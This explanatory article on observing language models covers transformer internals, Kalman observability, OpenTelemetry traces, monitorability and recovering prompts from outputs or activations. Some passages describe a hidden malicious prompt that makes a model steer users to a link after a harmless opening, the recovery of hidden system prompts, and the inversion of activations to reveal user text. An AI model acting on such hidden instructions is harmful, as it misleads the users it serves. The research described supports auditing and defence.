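# What LLM observability means: reading attention, internal representations and the causes of a language model's outputs

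## What a language model computes, and which parts of it can be recorded

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and returns a probability for every possible next piece of that text. In chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, software uses these probabilities to pick the next piece, appends it to the text and runs the network again until the answer is complete. A model's observability is how well an observer can tell what it is computing and why it produces a given output. Developers want observability to find faults, and outside auditors want it to check developers' claims.

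The computation consists of multiplications, additions and a few simple functions, and whoever runs the model can save every intermediate number. But no programmer wrote down what those numbers stand for, because training set the model's billions of parameters, called weights, by adjusting them until the predictions were good.

### One forward pass

Most large language models are variants of the transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A forward pass is one run of the network, from the input text to the probabilities for the next piece of text. A good continuation of "The keys to the cabinet" is "are". The nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular, so the model needs information from "keys", three words earlier, to get the verb right.

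First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose each word here is one token, so there are five positions. The model has a learned vector (a list of numbers), called an embedding, for every token in the vocabulary. The computation starts from the embeddings of these five tokens.

From there each position has a running vector, to which every layer adds its result. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream: at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The residual stream at one layer and position is an example of an activation, a vector that the model computes while processing a text. (Weights stay fixed from one text to the next; activations don't.)

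A layer has two parts, attention and a feed-forward network. Attention comes first and consists of several attention heads working in parallel. A head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, in proportions it computes itself. In a notation close to that of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one head at position $i$ computes

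$$q_i = x_i W_Q, \qquad k_j = x_j W_K, \qquad v_j = x_j W_V$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h})}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

Here $x_i$ is the residual stream at position $i$, and the four $W$ matrices are learned weights. The query $q_i$ works like a search term and the key $k_j$ like a label on position $j$; their dot product is large when the two match. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_h}$, where $d_h$ is the number of entries in the query, keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls. The softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, turns them into attention weights $a_{ij}$ between 0 and 1 that sum to 1. The value $v_j$ is the content the head copies from position $j$, and $W_O$ converts the weighted sum of these values back to the width of the residual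 stream.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a head at "cabinet" computes scores of 0, 3, 0, 0 and 1 for the five positions. The attention weights are then about 0.04, 0.78, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.11. Most of the mixture comes from "keys", and if the value vector there encodes "plural", that information is now available at "cabinet", where the model has to predict the verb. Attention weights can mislead about what the model relied on, so 0.78 is not necessarily the importance of "keys". Elhage and colleagues point out that a head computes where to copy from (using queries and keys) separately from what to copy (using values and $W_O$).

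The sums run only over positions $j \le i$, so the activations at "keys" are unaffected by "cabinet", which comes later. An observer therefore has to look for a word's effects at its own position or later. By itself, the formula doesn't account for word order or the distance between words, so position has to be encoded separately. Vaswani and colleagues added a position signal to the embeddings, while many newer models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position.

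The formula also does not cover every layer of current models. *Olmo 3*, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), restricts attention in three of every four layers to the most recent 4,096 tokens. According to *ArchSpace* (2026), the Qwen3.5 architecture has three Gated DeltaNet layers for each layer of full attention. A DeltaNet layer updates a memory matrix with each new token, so it has no softmax weights over earlier tokens to record.

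After the heads have added their outputs, the feed-forward network (also called an MLP) processes each position separately:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{\text{in}})\, W_{\text{out}}$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ expands the vector to several times its width, and $g$ is a simple non-linear function; in the original transformer it set negative numbers to zero. Each entry of the expanded vector is a neuron. Ferrando and colleagues interpret each column of $W_{\text{in}}$ as detecting a pattern, and the matching row of $W_{\text{out}}$ as the vector that the network adds to the residual stream in proportion to the neuron's activity. One neuron can respond to several unrelated things, so neurons can't be neatly catalogued by the pattern each one detects.

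After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix to get the logits, one score per vocabulary item. Because the residual stream is a sum, an observer with the activations and weights can split the logit for "are" into one term per head, one per feed-forward layer and one for the embedding. Models also rescale vectors, so the split treats the scaling factor from that pass as fixed. The terms cover only direct contributions. If a head in layer 3 matters because it changes what a head in layer 20 copies, that effect doesn't appear in the layer 3 head's term.

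### From logits to a word

Suppose the whole vocabulary is "are", "and" and "is", with logits of 2, 1 and 0. The softmax turns logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

At temperature $\tau = 1$, the probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. A higher temperature makes them more even, so at $\tau = 2$ they are 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. An observer who gets probabilities from a service therefore needs to know the temperature used to compute them.

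The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of its probability, here −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. These values are the logits shifted by the same constant. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a longer text is a product of many small numbers, while its log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.

Entropy measures how spread out the whole distribution is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

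In the example, the entropy is 0.83 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Three equally likely words would give the maximum, $\ln 3$ or 1.10. If the logit of "are" were 6 instead of 2, the entropy would fall to 0.06. Low entropy means that the model concentrates its probability on few tokens, but the token it favours can still be false.

Software then samples one token at random according to the probabilities. In the example, it picks "is" about 9% of the time, and the forward pass is the same in those runs as in the others. The random draw is therefore part of the reason the model wrote "is".

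### Four levels of access

An observer who sees only text can record prompts and answers and, by repeating a prompt, how often each answer occurs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least this black-box access, because the answers are concrete evidence of how the specific system behaves in practice. This is right for the prompts an auditor tries, but the system's behavior on other prompts has to be extrapolated.

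Some services return token probabilities along with the text. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of the chosen token, perhaps because earlier researchers had used fuller access to work out details of model architectures. An observer can't calculate the entropy from that one value. If the chosen token is "are", with a log-probability of −0.41, the remaining third of the probability could be on a single other word or spread across all of them. In the three-word vocabulary, the entropy could then be anything from 0.64 to 0.87 nats. With a realistic vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the upper limit is about 4.5 nats. Repeated sampling narrows the range but takes many queries.

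To record activations, the next level of access, an observer needs either the operator's cooperation or a copy of the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts activations, weights and gradients together as white-box access. (A gradient gives the rate at which an output changes as one number inside the model changes.) Having activations is different from having weights, though, because someone with only a log of saved activations can search it for patterns but cannot rerun the model with something altered.

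With a model's weights, researchers can run it on any text, make any alteration, and record every activation and gradient. With its training data, they can also investigate where the model learned something. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access, which includes the weights, typically leaves out the training data. Casper and colleagues put data in a separate category, outside-the-box access, along with code and documentation. One exception is *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), which released the final weights, the intermediate checkpoints and the training data. The 32-billion-parameter base model's training data comes to 5.5 trillion tokens, according to Ai2's *Olmo 3 1125 32B* model card.

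### How many numbers one token yields

The larger *Olmo 3* model has 64 layers, a residual stream 5,120 numbers wide, and 40 query heads per layer. Groups of five query heads share one set of keys and values, so there are 8 of those per layer. Its predecessor has the same shape, and the predecessor's configuration file on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, gives 27,648 neurons per layer and a vocabulary of 100,352. Hugging Face also hosts a third-party model on the *Olmo 3* architecture with the same number of neurons, so the figure very probably carries over. For "cabinet", the fifth token, the arithmetic is:

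| What an observer can save | Calculation | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, at the start and after each layer | 65 × 5,120 | 332,800 |
| Queries, keys and values | 64 × (40 + 8 + 8) × 128 | 458,752 |
| Attention weights | 64 × 40 × 5 | 12,800 |
| Neurons | 64 × 27,648 | 1,769,472 |
| Logits | 1 × 100,352 | 100,352 |
| Total | | 2,674,176 |

At two bytes per number, that is a little over 5 megabytes for one token, about the size of a photograph. Only the attention weights grow with the length of the text, and the last token of a 65,536-token document would have about 50 million of them. Saving all this takes little programming skill. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists a setting, `output_hidden_states`, that returns the residual stream, and a few lines of code capture the rest.

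The residual stream is harder to understand than to record. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole space of the residual stream, and every matrix that interacts with it to match, without changing the model's behaviour. So there is no reason to expect entry number 3,017 to stand for anything by itself. If the stream encodes "plural", it may do so in a direction that mixes thousands of entries. Many neurons also share this space. Halfway through the larger *Olmo 3* model, about 885,000 neurons have added their outputs to a vector of 5,120 numbers, or about 173 neurons for each number.

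### Readable and used, correlation and intervention

Suppose an observer finds a way to tell, from the activation at "cabinet", whether the subject of the sentence is singular or plural. That information is then readable, meaning that someone can extract it. This doesn't show that the information is used, meaning that the model's output depends on it. The observer may well be able to tell from the same activation that the text began with a capital letter, but the choice between "are" and "is" need not depend on that.

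Evidence that something is readable from the activations is correlational. The observer collects many sentences and finds an activation pattern that correlates with plural subjects, but the pattern may track something else. In most ordinary sentences the noun nearest the verb is also the subject, so a pattern that tracks whether the last noun was plural will correlate with "are" nearly as well as one that tracks the subject. "The keys to the cabinet" distinguishes the two because its subject is plural and its last noun is singular, but a collection of sentences may contain few such cases. Even a perfect match with the subject would not show that later layers depend on the pattern.

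To settle that, the observer has to intervene by changing something and seeing what happens to the output. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means removing or neutralising a part of the input or the model and measuring how the output changes. Ferrando and colleagues measure the effect of an input token as the output's probability with the token present minus its probability with the token deleted.

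A token can influence a model's prediction even if deleting it doesn't change the probability of the next word, because the text may carry the same information twice. In "The keys, all of them," deleting "keys" may leave "are" just as likely to come next, because "all of them" also signals a plural.

Which interventions an observer can make also depends on access. Anyone who can type a prompt can test whether the output depends on the word "keys" by replacing it with "key" and checking whether "are" changes to "is". Testing whether the output depends on a particular pattern in the activations at "cabinet" requires altering those activations during a forward pass, so the observer has to run the model or have its operator do it.

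## Three meanings of observability

In control theory, a system is observable if someone outside it can work out its internal state. Software companies use the word for the records they keep of a running application. Researchers who study language models also use it for reading a model's computation from its activations and weights. A model can be observable in one sense and not in another, so calling it "observable" without specifying the sense gives readers very little information.

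### Recovering a hidden state from outputs

A system's state is the set of numbers that, together with its future inputs, determines what it does next. For a car moving along a straight road at constant speed, the state is its position and velocity. *Observability*, a reference page from the engineering association IEEE, defines a system as observable if an observer can infer its state from its inputs and outputs over a finite time, so two different starting states never produce the same outputs. The engineer Rudolf Kalman introduced the concept in 1960.

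Kalman's test applies to linear systems whose matrices don't change. Leaving out the inputs, whose effect the observer knows and can subtract, such a system is

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

where $x_t$ is the state, $A$ describes how it changes from one step to the next, and $C$ describes what the sensor measures. The first reading is then $Cx_0$, the second is $CAx_0$, and the third is $CA^2x_0$. For a state of $n$ numbers, the observer stacks $n$ readings:

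$$\begin{bmatrix} y_0 \\ y_1 \\ \vdots \\ y_{n-1} \end{bmatrix} = \mathcal{O}\, x_0, \qquad \mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

These equations have exactly one solution for $x_0$ if the observability matrix $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that $n$ of its rows are linearly independent. If the rank is lower, several starting states fit the same readings. More readings don't help, because $A^n$ is always a linear combination of the lower powers of $A$, so every further row repeats information from the earlier ones.

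Each second, the car's position grows by its velocity and its velocity stays the same, so

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

Suppose a satellite receiver measures position. Then $C = [1, 0]$ and $CA = [1, 1]$, which gives

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{rank } 2$$

Two readings are enough. If they are 10 and 13 metres, the car started at 10 metres and moves at 3 metres per second.

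Now suppose the only sensor is a speedometer. Then $C = [0, 1]$ and $CA = [0, 1]$, which gives

$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \text{rank } 1$$

The speedometer reads 3 every second whether the car started at 10 metres or at 10 kilometres, so the car's position cannot be determined from the readings, however accurate they are.

An observer may estimate the state badly even when the observability matrix has full rank. If the receiver takes its two readings a hundredth of a second apart, the rank is still 2, but a one-millimetre error in one reading shifts the estimated velocity by 0.1 metres per second. IEEE describes a finer measure, the observability Gramian, whose small eigenvalues correspond to parts of the state that are nearly unobservable. For two readings the Gramian is $\mathcal{O}^T\mathcal{O}$, and its smaller eigenvalue falls from 0.38 when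 the readings are a second apart to 0.00005 when they are a hundredth of a second apart.

When a language model writes an answer, its state is what it has stored from earlier tokens, such as their keys and values, and its outputs are the new tokens. Anyone with the weights and the full text can rerun the model and get the state. Kalman's question matters for an observer who lacks the weights or part of the text, such as a customer who can't see the operator's hidden instructions. The rank test doesn't carry over, because transformers aren't linear. In a non-linear system, observability can depend on the path the system takes, so a language model could be observable on one text and not on another.

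Some language models have layers that resemble the car equations more closely. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) studies Mamba, a family of models that carry a state from token to token through matrices like $A$ and $C$. These matrices change with each token, so the test for fixed matrices doesn't apply directly. Mabrok and Zafari use related mathematics to score how strongly each token influences later outputs. This score doesn't measure observability, because a strong influence on the outputs doesn't make the whole state recoverable. For example, the speedometer's readings depend entirely on the car's state but don't reveal its position.

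### Metrics, logs and traces

In *What is LLM observability?*, on IBM's website, Noble and Harkar define the term as the real-time collection of data about a model's or application's behavior, performance and outputs. The data come in three forms. A metric is a number tracked over time, such as the average response time. A log is a list of timestamped events. A trace follows one request through the application and consists of spans, one for each operation. Each span has a start, an end and labelled values called attributes.

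The metrics Noble and Harkar list include response time, error rate, memory use, tokens processed and the correctness of answers. Software can measure most of these automatically, but a person or another program must judge whether an answer is correct.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes common names for all this data so that tools from different companies can read one another's records. Its conventions for generative AI cover calls to language models and the steps around them. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot, "Can I return my kettle?" The kettle arrived 40 days ago, and the shop accepts returns for 30 days. With invented numbers, the trace could look like this:

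| Span | Duration | Attributes |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 3.6 s | Name of the chatbot; contains the four spans below |
| `chat` | 1.5 s | Model name, temperature 0, 412 input tokens, 31 output tokens, finish reason `tool_calls` |
| `execute_tool` | 0.4 s | Tool `get_order`; result: delivered 40 days ago |
| `retrieval` | 0.3 s | Document "Return policy", relevance score 0.91 |
| `chat` | 1.2 s | Model name, temperature 0, 1,160 input tokens, 12 output tokens, finish reason `stop`; answer: "Yes, you can return the kettle for a full refund." |

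OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* walks through a trace with the same nesting. In its opening example, an agent took 45 seconds to answer a simple question, and the developer wants to know whether the model, a tool or a series of retries was slow. The developer can read this directly from the durations of the spans.

Most traces contain less than the table does. For a successful call, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the operation type and the provider's name, plus a few other values, such as the model's name, when they are available. It recommends recording the temperature, token counts and finish reason. Prompts, answers and system instructions (the operator's standing instructions to the model) are opt-in because they are likely to contain personal data. With the default settings, the shop's trace would include the length of the chatbot's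 answer, 12 tokens, but not the text promising a refund.

Some of the attributes are also easy to misread. The provider name may be wrong, because many services accept requests in OpenAI's format and the recording software can't always tell them apart. The finish reason records why the model stopped writing, for instance because it completed its answer or requested a tool. It doesn't explain why the model wrote "Yes".

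OpenTelemetry's full list of attributes, *Gen AI*, also covers retrieved documents, the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, and an evaluator's score for an answer and explanation of that score. The list has no attributes for activations, attention weights or log-probabilities. A developer could add custom fields for them, but only if the model's provider returned the data.

Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, still labels them "Development", and had published no official release there by 21 August. A notice on the old pages, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, confirms that the project no longer maintains those pages. In May, the database company Greptime (2026) wrote on its blog that it had found no public timeline for a stable version.

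OpenTelemetry says that software already using version 1.36 or earlier should keep using it by default, so two applications can record the same thing under different names. For example, the number of tokens in a prompt used to be called `gen_ai.usage.prompt_tokens` and is now called `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`. An auditor who searches traces for only one name will miss the data recorded under the other.

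### Reading the computation itself

In interpretability research, observability is the degree to which an observer with access to activations and weights can establish what the numbers represent and how they lead to the output. For the kettle, the observer would want to know whether some pattern in the activations encodes that 40 days is more than 30. If it does, the next question is whether the word "Yes" depended on that pattern. Nothing in the trace bears on either question, even with every optional field switched on. (Some interpretability researchers also use "observability" more narrowly, for a statistic they compute with probes, which are small classifiers trained on activations.)

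A control engineer could object that this use of the word reverses Kalman's problem. Kalman's observer has to infer the internal state from the outputs, while someone with a model's activations measures the internal state directly. In the car example, this is like having sensors for both position and velocity. $C$ is then the identity matrix, which has rank 2 by itself, so a single reading gives the whole state.

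But the observer still doesn't know what the numbers represent. Kalman's observer does, because an engineer chose position and velocity as the state and wrote down $A$ and $C$ to match. Suppose the car's computer instead stored two unlabelled numbers, position plus velocity and position minus velocity. If the car were at 10 metres and moving at 3 metres per second, the numbers would be 13 and 7, and a second later 16 and 10. An observer who reads both numbers has the complete state, but has to compare them with where the car actually is to discover that half their sum is the position.

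Kalman's rank test doesn't show whether the individual numbers in the state mean anything to a person. If an invertible matrix $R$ mixes those numbers, so that $x' = Rx$, the observability matrix becomes $\mathcal{O}R^{-1}$, which has the same rank. An observer of a language model has the same problem as in the car computer example, but with thousands of numbers per vector.

So there is something left to find out, and calling this observability is reasonable, but it lacks Kalman's guarantee that only one state fits the readings when the rank is full. Interpretability has no comparable test for meanings, so an observer has to rule out rival interpretations case by case, as with the plural subject and the plural last noun.

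### Five layers of AI observability

*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, April 2026) proposes a taxonomy that covers both the software and the interpretability senses of observability. Sisodia is an engineer at the software company Red Hat. The last column below compares each layer with the three meanings and isn't part of the taxonomy.

| Layer | What the observer monitors | Access | Closest meaning |
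|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Model internals | Activations and attention patterns | White-box | Interpretability |
| 2. Confidence and calibration | The confidence the model states with its answer | The output, after special training | Control theory, loosely |
| 3. Behavioural monitoring | Chain of thought, tool calls, answers | Text and actions | Control theory, loosely |
| 4. Operational intelligence | Summaries of metrics, logs and traces | The application's records | Software operations |
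| 5. Infrastructure tracing | Processor timings, memory use, traffic between machines | The servers | Software operations |

Confidence scores and chains of thought (the reasoning text a model writes before its answer) are outputs from which an observer tries to infer something hidden, as Kalman's observer does. Kalman's theory includes a test of whether the outputs determine what is hidden, but neither of these approaches does. An application can also record both in its traces, so in practice they are part of software operations too.

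Sisodia's example for the confidence layer is a training method by Damani and colleagues at MIT. The model states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1 with each answer, and its reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.9 therefore costs 0.81, and the same answer with a confidence of 0.3 costs only 0.09. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the typical gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. An operator could use such scores to send doubtful answers to a person. They tell the operator how often answers with a given score are right, but not what led to any particular answer.

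According to Sisodia, the layer of model internals gives the most faithful signal of what a model "believes". The evidence is one method by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, which reads simple statements such as "Greg works as a nurse" from activations. When the researchers distorted the model's answers with hostile instructions or other manipulations, these statements were more faithful to the text than the answers were. This is good evidence for simple facts that a text states explicitly. It is much weaker evidence for a judgement such as whether a kettle qualifies for a refund, and it shows only that the facts can be read from the activations, not that the model used them.

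Infrastructure tracing also looks inside the system, but at how the hardware runs the model. TRUFFLD, for example, records when operations start and finish on the model's graphics processors. Sisodia reports near-perfect detection of abnormal steps on one model, Qwen3-8B. An engineer can use these timings to find out why a server is slow, but the time a matrix multiplication took doesn't reveal the numbers in the matrix or what they represent.

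The taxonomy rests on five papers, roughly one per layer, and Sisodia's own monitoring tool, so it is one engineer's arrangement, not an agreed standard. Sisodia's main complaint is still plausible, because the review found no system that connects the layers. If a model's confidence is low, for example, the operator can't tell whether the question was hard or the server ran short of memory and discarded stored keys and values. The example is a little weak, since serving software often recomputes them, which makes the answer slower but not less certain.

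### Transparency, interpretability, explainability and monitorability

Authors use these four words inconsistently, and sometimes as synonyms for observability. They are more useful when each names something different.

Transparency is how much the developer and the operator disclose, including weights, training data, documentation and which model a service is running. It depends on people's decisions, so a company can change it quickly by publishing a file. Interpretability is how well a person can understand the model's computation. Unlike observability, it doesn't depend on what access a particular observer has. If researchers worked out how a model compares dates, the model would be more interpretable, but a customer who sees only its answers still couldn't observe any more than before.

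Explainability is how well someone can give understandable reasons for a particular output. Those reasons may be wrong, so their faithfulness, or how well they match the actual computation, needs a separate check. Monitorability is how well a monitor with stated access can detect a stated property, such as whether an answer contradicts the shop's policy. The monitor doesn't have to explain anything. Sisodia describes a measure from OpenAI that multiplies the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it lets through. A monitor that catches 80% of bad cases and lets through 90% of good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

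Suppose the shop has switched on every optional field, so its records are complete, but nobody can explain why the chatbot promised a refund. In the software sense, this application is as observable as it can be. The trace shows that the retrieval step found the right policy, the tool returned the right date, and the temperature was 0, so the software took the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. The fault must therefore lie in what the model did with a correct prompt, which the records don't cover.

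*OpenTelemetry for AI Observability*, a post by the AI monitoring vendor Fiddler AI, describes a different limit: telemetry captures what happened but not whether it was good. An evaluator can add a score to the trace, and the shop would then know that the answer was wrong, but still not why the model gave it.

The chatbot is nevertheless easy to monitor for this fault, because a short program can compare the delivery date with the policy and flag every wrong "Yes". The model will probably also explain its answer if the customer asks. It might write that kettles have a longer return period, which sounds reasonable but misstates the policy. Even an explanation that states the policy correctly could misdescribe the model's computation. The shop can also change the prompt, for instance by replacing 40 days with 400, and check whether the answer changes, but then it is running an experiment rather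 than reading its records.

Suppose the shop runs the same prompt on *Olmo 3*, whose developer released the weights and the training data. The model is about as transparent as a language model can be. The shop can save every number it computes, so it wouldn't need Kalman's observer to estimate the internal state from outputs. The calculation used earlier for "cabinet" gives about 5.6 million numbers for the last of the 1,160 input tokens alone, more than half of them attention weights.

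In one sense, these numbers are a complete explanation, because anyone who repeats the multiplications and additions will get the same probabilities for the next token. But a person can't follow millions of steps, and the list doesn't show which steps would have to be different for the model to write "No". Someone who understood the computation could predict what the model would answer if the policy allowed 60 days or the customer had bought a toaster. With only the recorded numbers, the shop has to run the model again for each change.

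## What outputs alone can reveal

Most people who use a language model see only its text. For them, Kalman's question is whether two different internal states could produce the same text. If so, they could not tell from the text which state the model was in. Liu, Soatto and colleagues asked this about transformers in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (2024), later published as *Observability of Latent States in Generative AI Models* (2025). They found that the text determines the state if the observer sees all of it, but generally not if the operator hides part of the prompt.

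### The state as a window of tokens

A transformer computes each new token from its context window, the most recent $c$ tokens of the text. Liu and colleagues take this window as the state. At every step the oldest token drops out, the others move up one place, and the new token takes the last place:

$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) \quad (i < c), \qquad x_c(t+1) = \pi(\phi(x(t)))$$

Here $\phi$ is the network, which turns the window into logits, and $\pi$ picks a token from the logits.

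Suppose the window holds five tokens and the observer knows none of them. Once the model has written one visible token, the observer knows the last token in the window. After five, the observer knows the whole window. In general, $c$ visible tokens are enough to reconstruct the full state, whatever the window held at the start. The proof assumes that $\pi$ always picks the same token from the same logits, but the result also holds for random sampling, because the observer sees whichever token is chosen.

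This recovers the current state, but the starting state may stay unknown because many prompts lead to the same answer. In practice, visible output rarely fills the window. The shop's chatbot wrote 12 tokens about the kettle, while current models have windows of tens of thousands of tokens or more. The more useful case is an observer who knows the whole prompt, and so knows the state from the first step on.

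The theorem is nearly trivial because it defines the state as text that the observer has already read. The observer can compute the activations from that text only by rerunning the model with its weights, and the theorem does not show what those activations represent. A customer who knew the shop's entire prompt would know the complete state but not why the chatbot wrote "Yes".

The argument also applies only to models whose memory is a window of tokens. In Mamba, earlier tokens fade inside a hidden vector instead of dropping out, so an observer who missed the beginning can't wait for the window to fill. Mabrok and Zafari describe observability for such a model as the degree to which the hidden vector is reflected in the logits. The guarantee can also fail for a transformer that feeds a vector, instead of a token, back into its next step. Liu and colleagues prove that some models of this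 sort produce the same output from every starting state. Others may still be observable, but someone would have to check each one.

### Hidden system prompts

A customer of the shop doesn't see the system prompt, which stays in the context window throughout the conversation. To measure how much this matters, Liu and colleagues put a hidden one-token system prompt in front of sentences from a standard dataset, trying 100 different tokens. They had the model always pick the most probable next token. With GPT-2, an early model from OpenAI, up to 35% of the hidden tokens led to the same text, even after 100 tokens of output. With Meta's LLaMA-2-7B, the figure was 20%.

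Observers can learn more from outputs by choosing the prompt. When the researchers optimised the user's prompt to tell hidden tokens apart, the largest group of tokens that could not be distinguished from GPT-2's output shrank to about 1% of 1,000 candidates. But the optimised prompt consisted of vectors instead of words, so a customer couldn't type it.

These percentages don't carry over to real products. A system prompt of several hundred words usually changes the output far more than one arbitrary token does, so it is easier to detect. But its exact wording is harder to identify, because there are far more candidates, including many paraphrases that would lead to the same answers. A customer might well work out that a shop's chatbot has instructions about returns without being able to recover their wording.

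A more worrying experiment used hidden prompts that have no visible effect at first. When asked whether large language models are dangerous, LLaMA-2-7B began with the same definition of a language model under a harmless hidden prompt and a malicious one, but under the malicious prompt it then told the user to visit a link. The malicious prompt was again a vector, and Liu and colleagues found one in less than ten minutes. An observer who had tested only the opening sentence would have had no warning. Operators who hide a model's chain of thought create a similar gap in what an observer can see, because the hidden reasoning is also part of the context window.

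An observer can recover more from many outputs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes SALVE, a method that searches for a prompt that would make a model behave as a given dataset suggests. SALVE approximately recovered the system prompts under which other models had generated their data. The recovered prompts aren't fully reliable. In a related test on data selected for flattery, one prompt correctly included a promise to give only compliments, but it also included a warning about being judgmental about carbs.

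### From activations back to the prompt

The reverse question is whether activations determine the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that two different prompts almost never produce the same final activation at their last token. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. The result needed proof because some operations inside a transformer discard information, which could make the activations for two prompts identical. Many models subtract the average from a vector, for example, so (1, 2, 3) and (6, 7, 8) come out the same.

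The proof starts with two different prompts, such as "The keys to the cabinet" and "The key to the cabinet". The squared distance between their activations is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it exactly near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of falling in. For example, a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere has finitely many roots, so a random real number has probability zero of being one of them.

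Nikolaou and colleagues construct weights that keep the two prompts apart, so the distance isn't zero for every choice of weights. Random initial weights therefore separate the two prompts with probability one. Because the number of possible prompts is finite, random initial weights also separate all of them with probability one. Training preserves this, because a step of gradient descent (the usual procedure for adjusting weights) can't move a whole region of possible weights into the zero-volume set where the distance between two prompts is zero.

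The theorem assumes smooth components, initial weights drawn from a continuous distribution, and a finite number of training steps of limited size. A developer could still deliberately build a model for which the result doesn't hold, for instance by giving two words the same embedding.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions. They compared the activations of 100,000 prompts in six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found none. The threshold for a collision was a distance of 0.000001, and the smallest distance in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations and appended every word in the model's vocabulary to each. For Google's Gemma 3, this produced about 343 billion pairs, and none collided.

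The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but real computers round numbers. The final activation of the larger *Olmo 3* model consists of 5,120 numbers, and at 16 bits each they can take at most $2^{81,920}$ different values. There are about $2^{83,000}$ possible prompts of 5,000 tokens, so some of them must produce the same activation. This doesn't conflict with the experiments because nearly all of these prompts are gibberish.

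Rounding also matters in tests. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits. Nikolaou and colleagues had found none at 4 bits, but they rounded the weights instead of the activations. Von Strauss also points out that the proof doesn't cover clipping or low-precision training. Both are common when training large models, so for those models the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

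The blog post *Language models are injective and hence invertible* notes that the paper's title, which it shares, could be called misleading or deliberately provocative. A language model is not injective from prompt to text, since countless questions have the answer "Yes". *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) adds that transformers aren't invertible for arbitrary input vectors either, only for inputs that are actual language. It proposes calling a model invertible if someone can find the inverse in practice.

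SipIt, a practical method from Nikolaou and colleagues, recovers a prompt from the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. It tries candidates for the first token until the computed activation matches the recorded one, then keeps that token and moves on to the second. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$, this takes at most $T \times V$ attempts, and SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens exactly, in 28 seconds on average. Trying candidates in random order took more than an hour.

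In principle, the last activation alone is enough to recover the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also distinguishes whether a single correct answer exists from how hard it is to compute.

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) concludes that any system that stores or transmits activations is effectively handling a lossless copy of the user's text. If an operator gives an auditor the weights and activations, withholding the prompts therefore does not keep them private.

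Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that if an interpretability method fails to find something about the prompt in the activations, the information is still there. This is right within the theorem's assumptions. But if the last activation determines the whole prompt, every property of the prompt can in principle be read from it, so finding a property there doesn't show that the model uses it.

### What logits add to text

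To compute the logits, a model rescales its final activation and multiplies it by a matrix. In *Olmo 3*, this matrix turns 5,120 numbers into 100,352. If its rank is 5,120, one reading of the logits is enough to determine the rescaled activation, as with the car that has sensors for both position and velocity. Turning the logits into probabilities loses only a constant that is the same for every word. An observer with the matrix and all the probabilities therefore has 100,352 equations for 5,121 unknowns, which are the 5,120 numbers in the rescaled activation and the constant.

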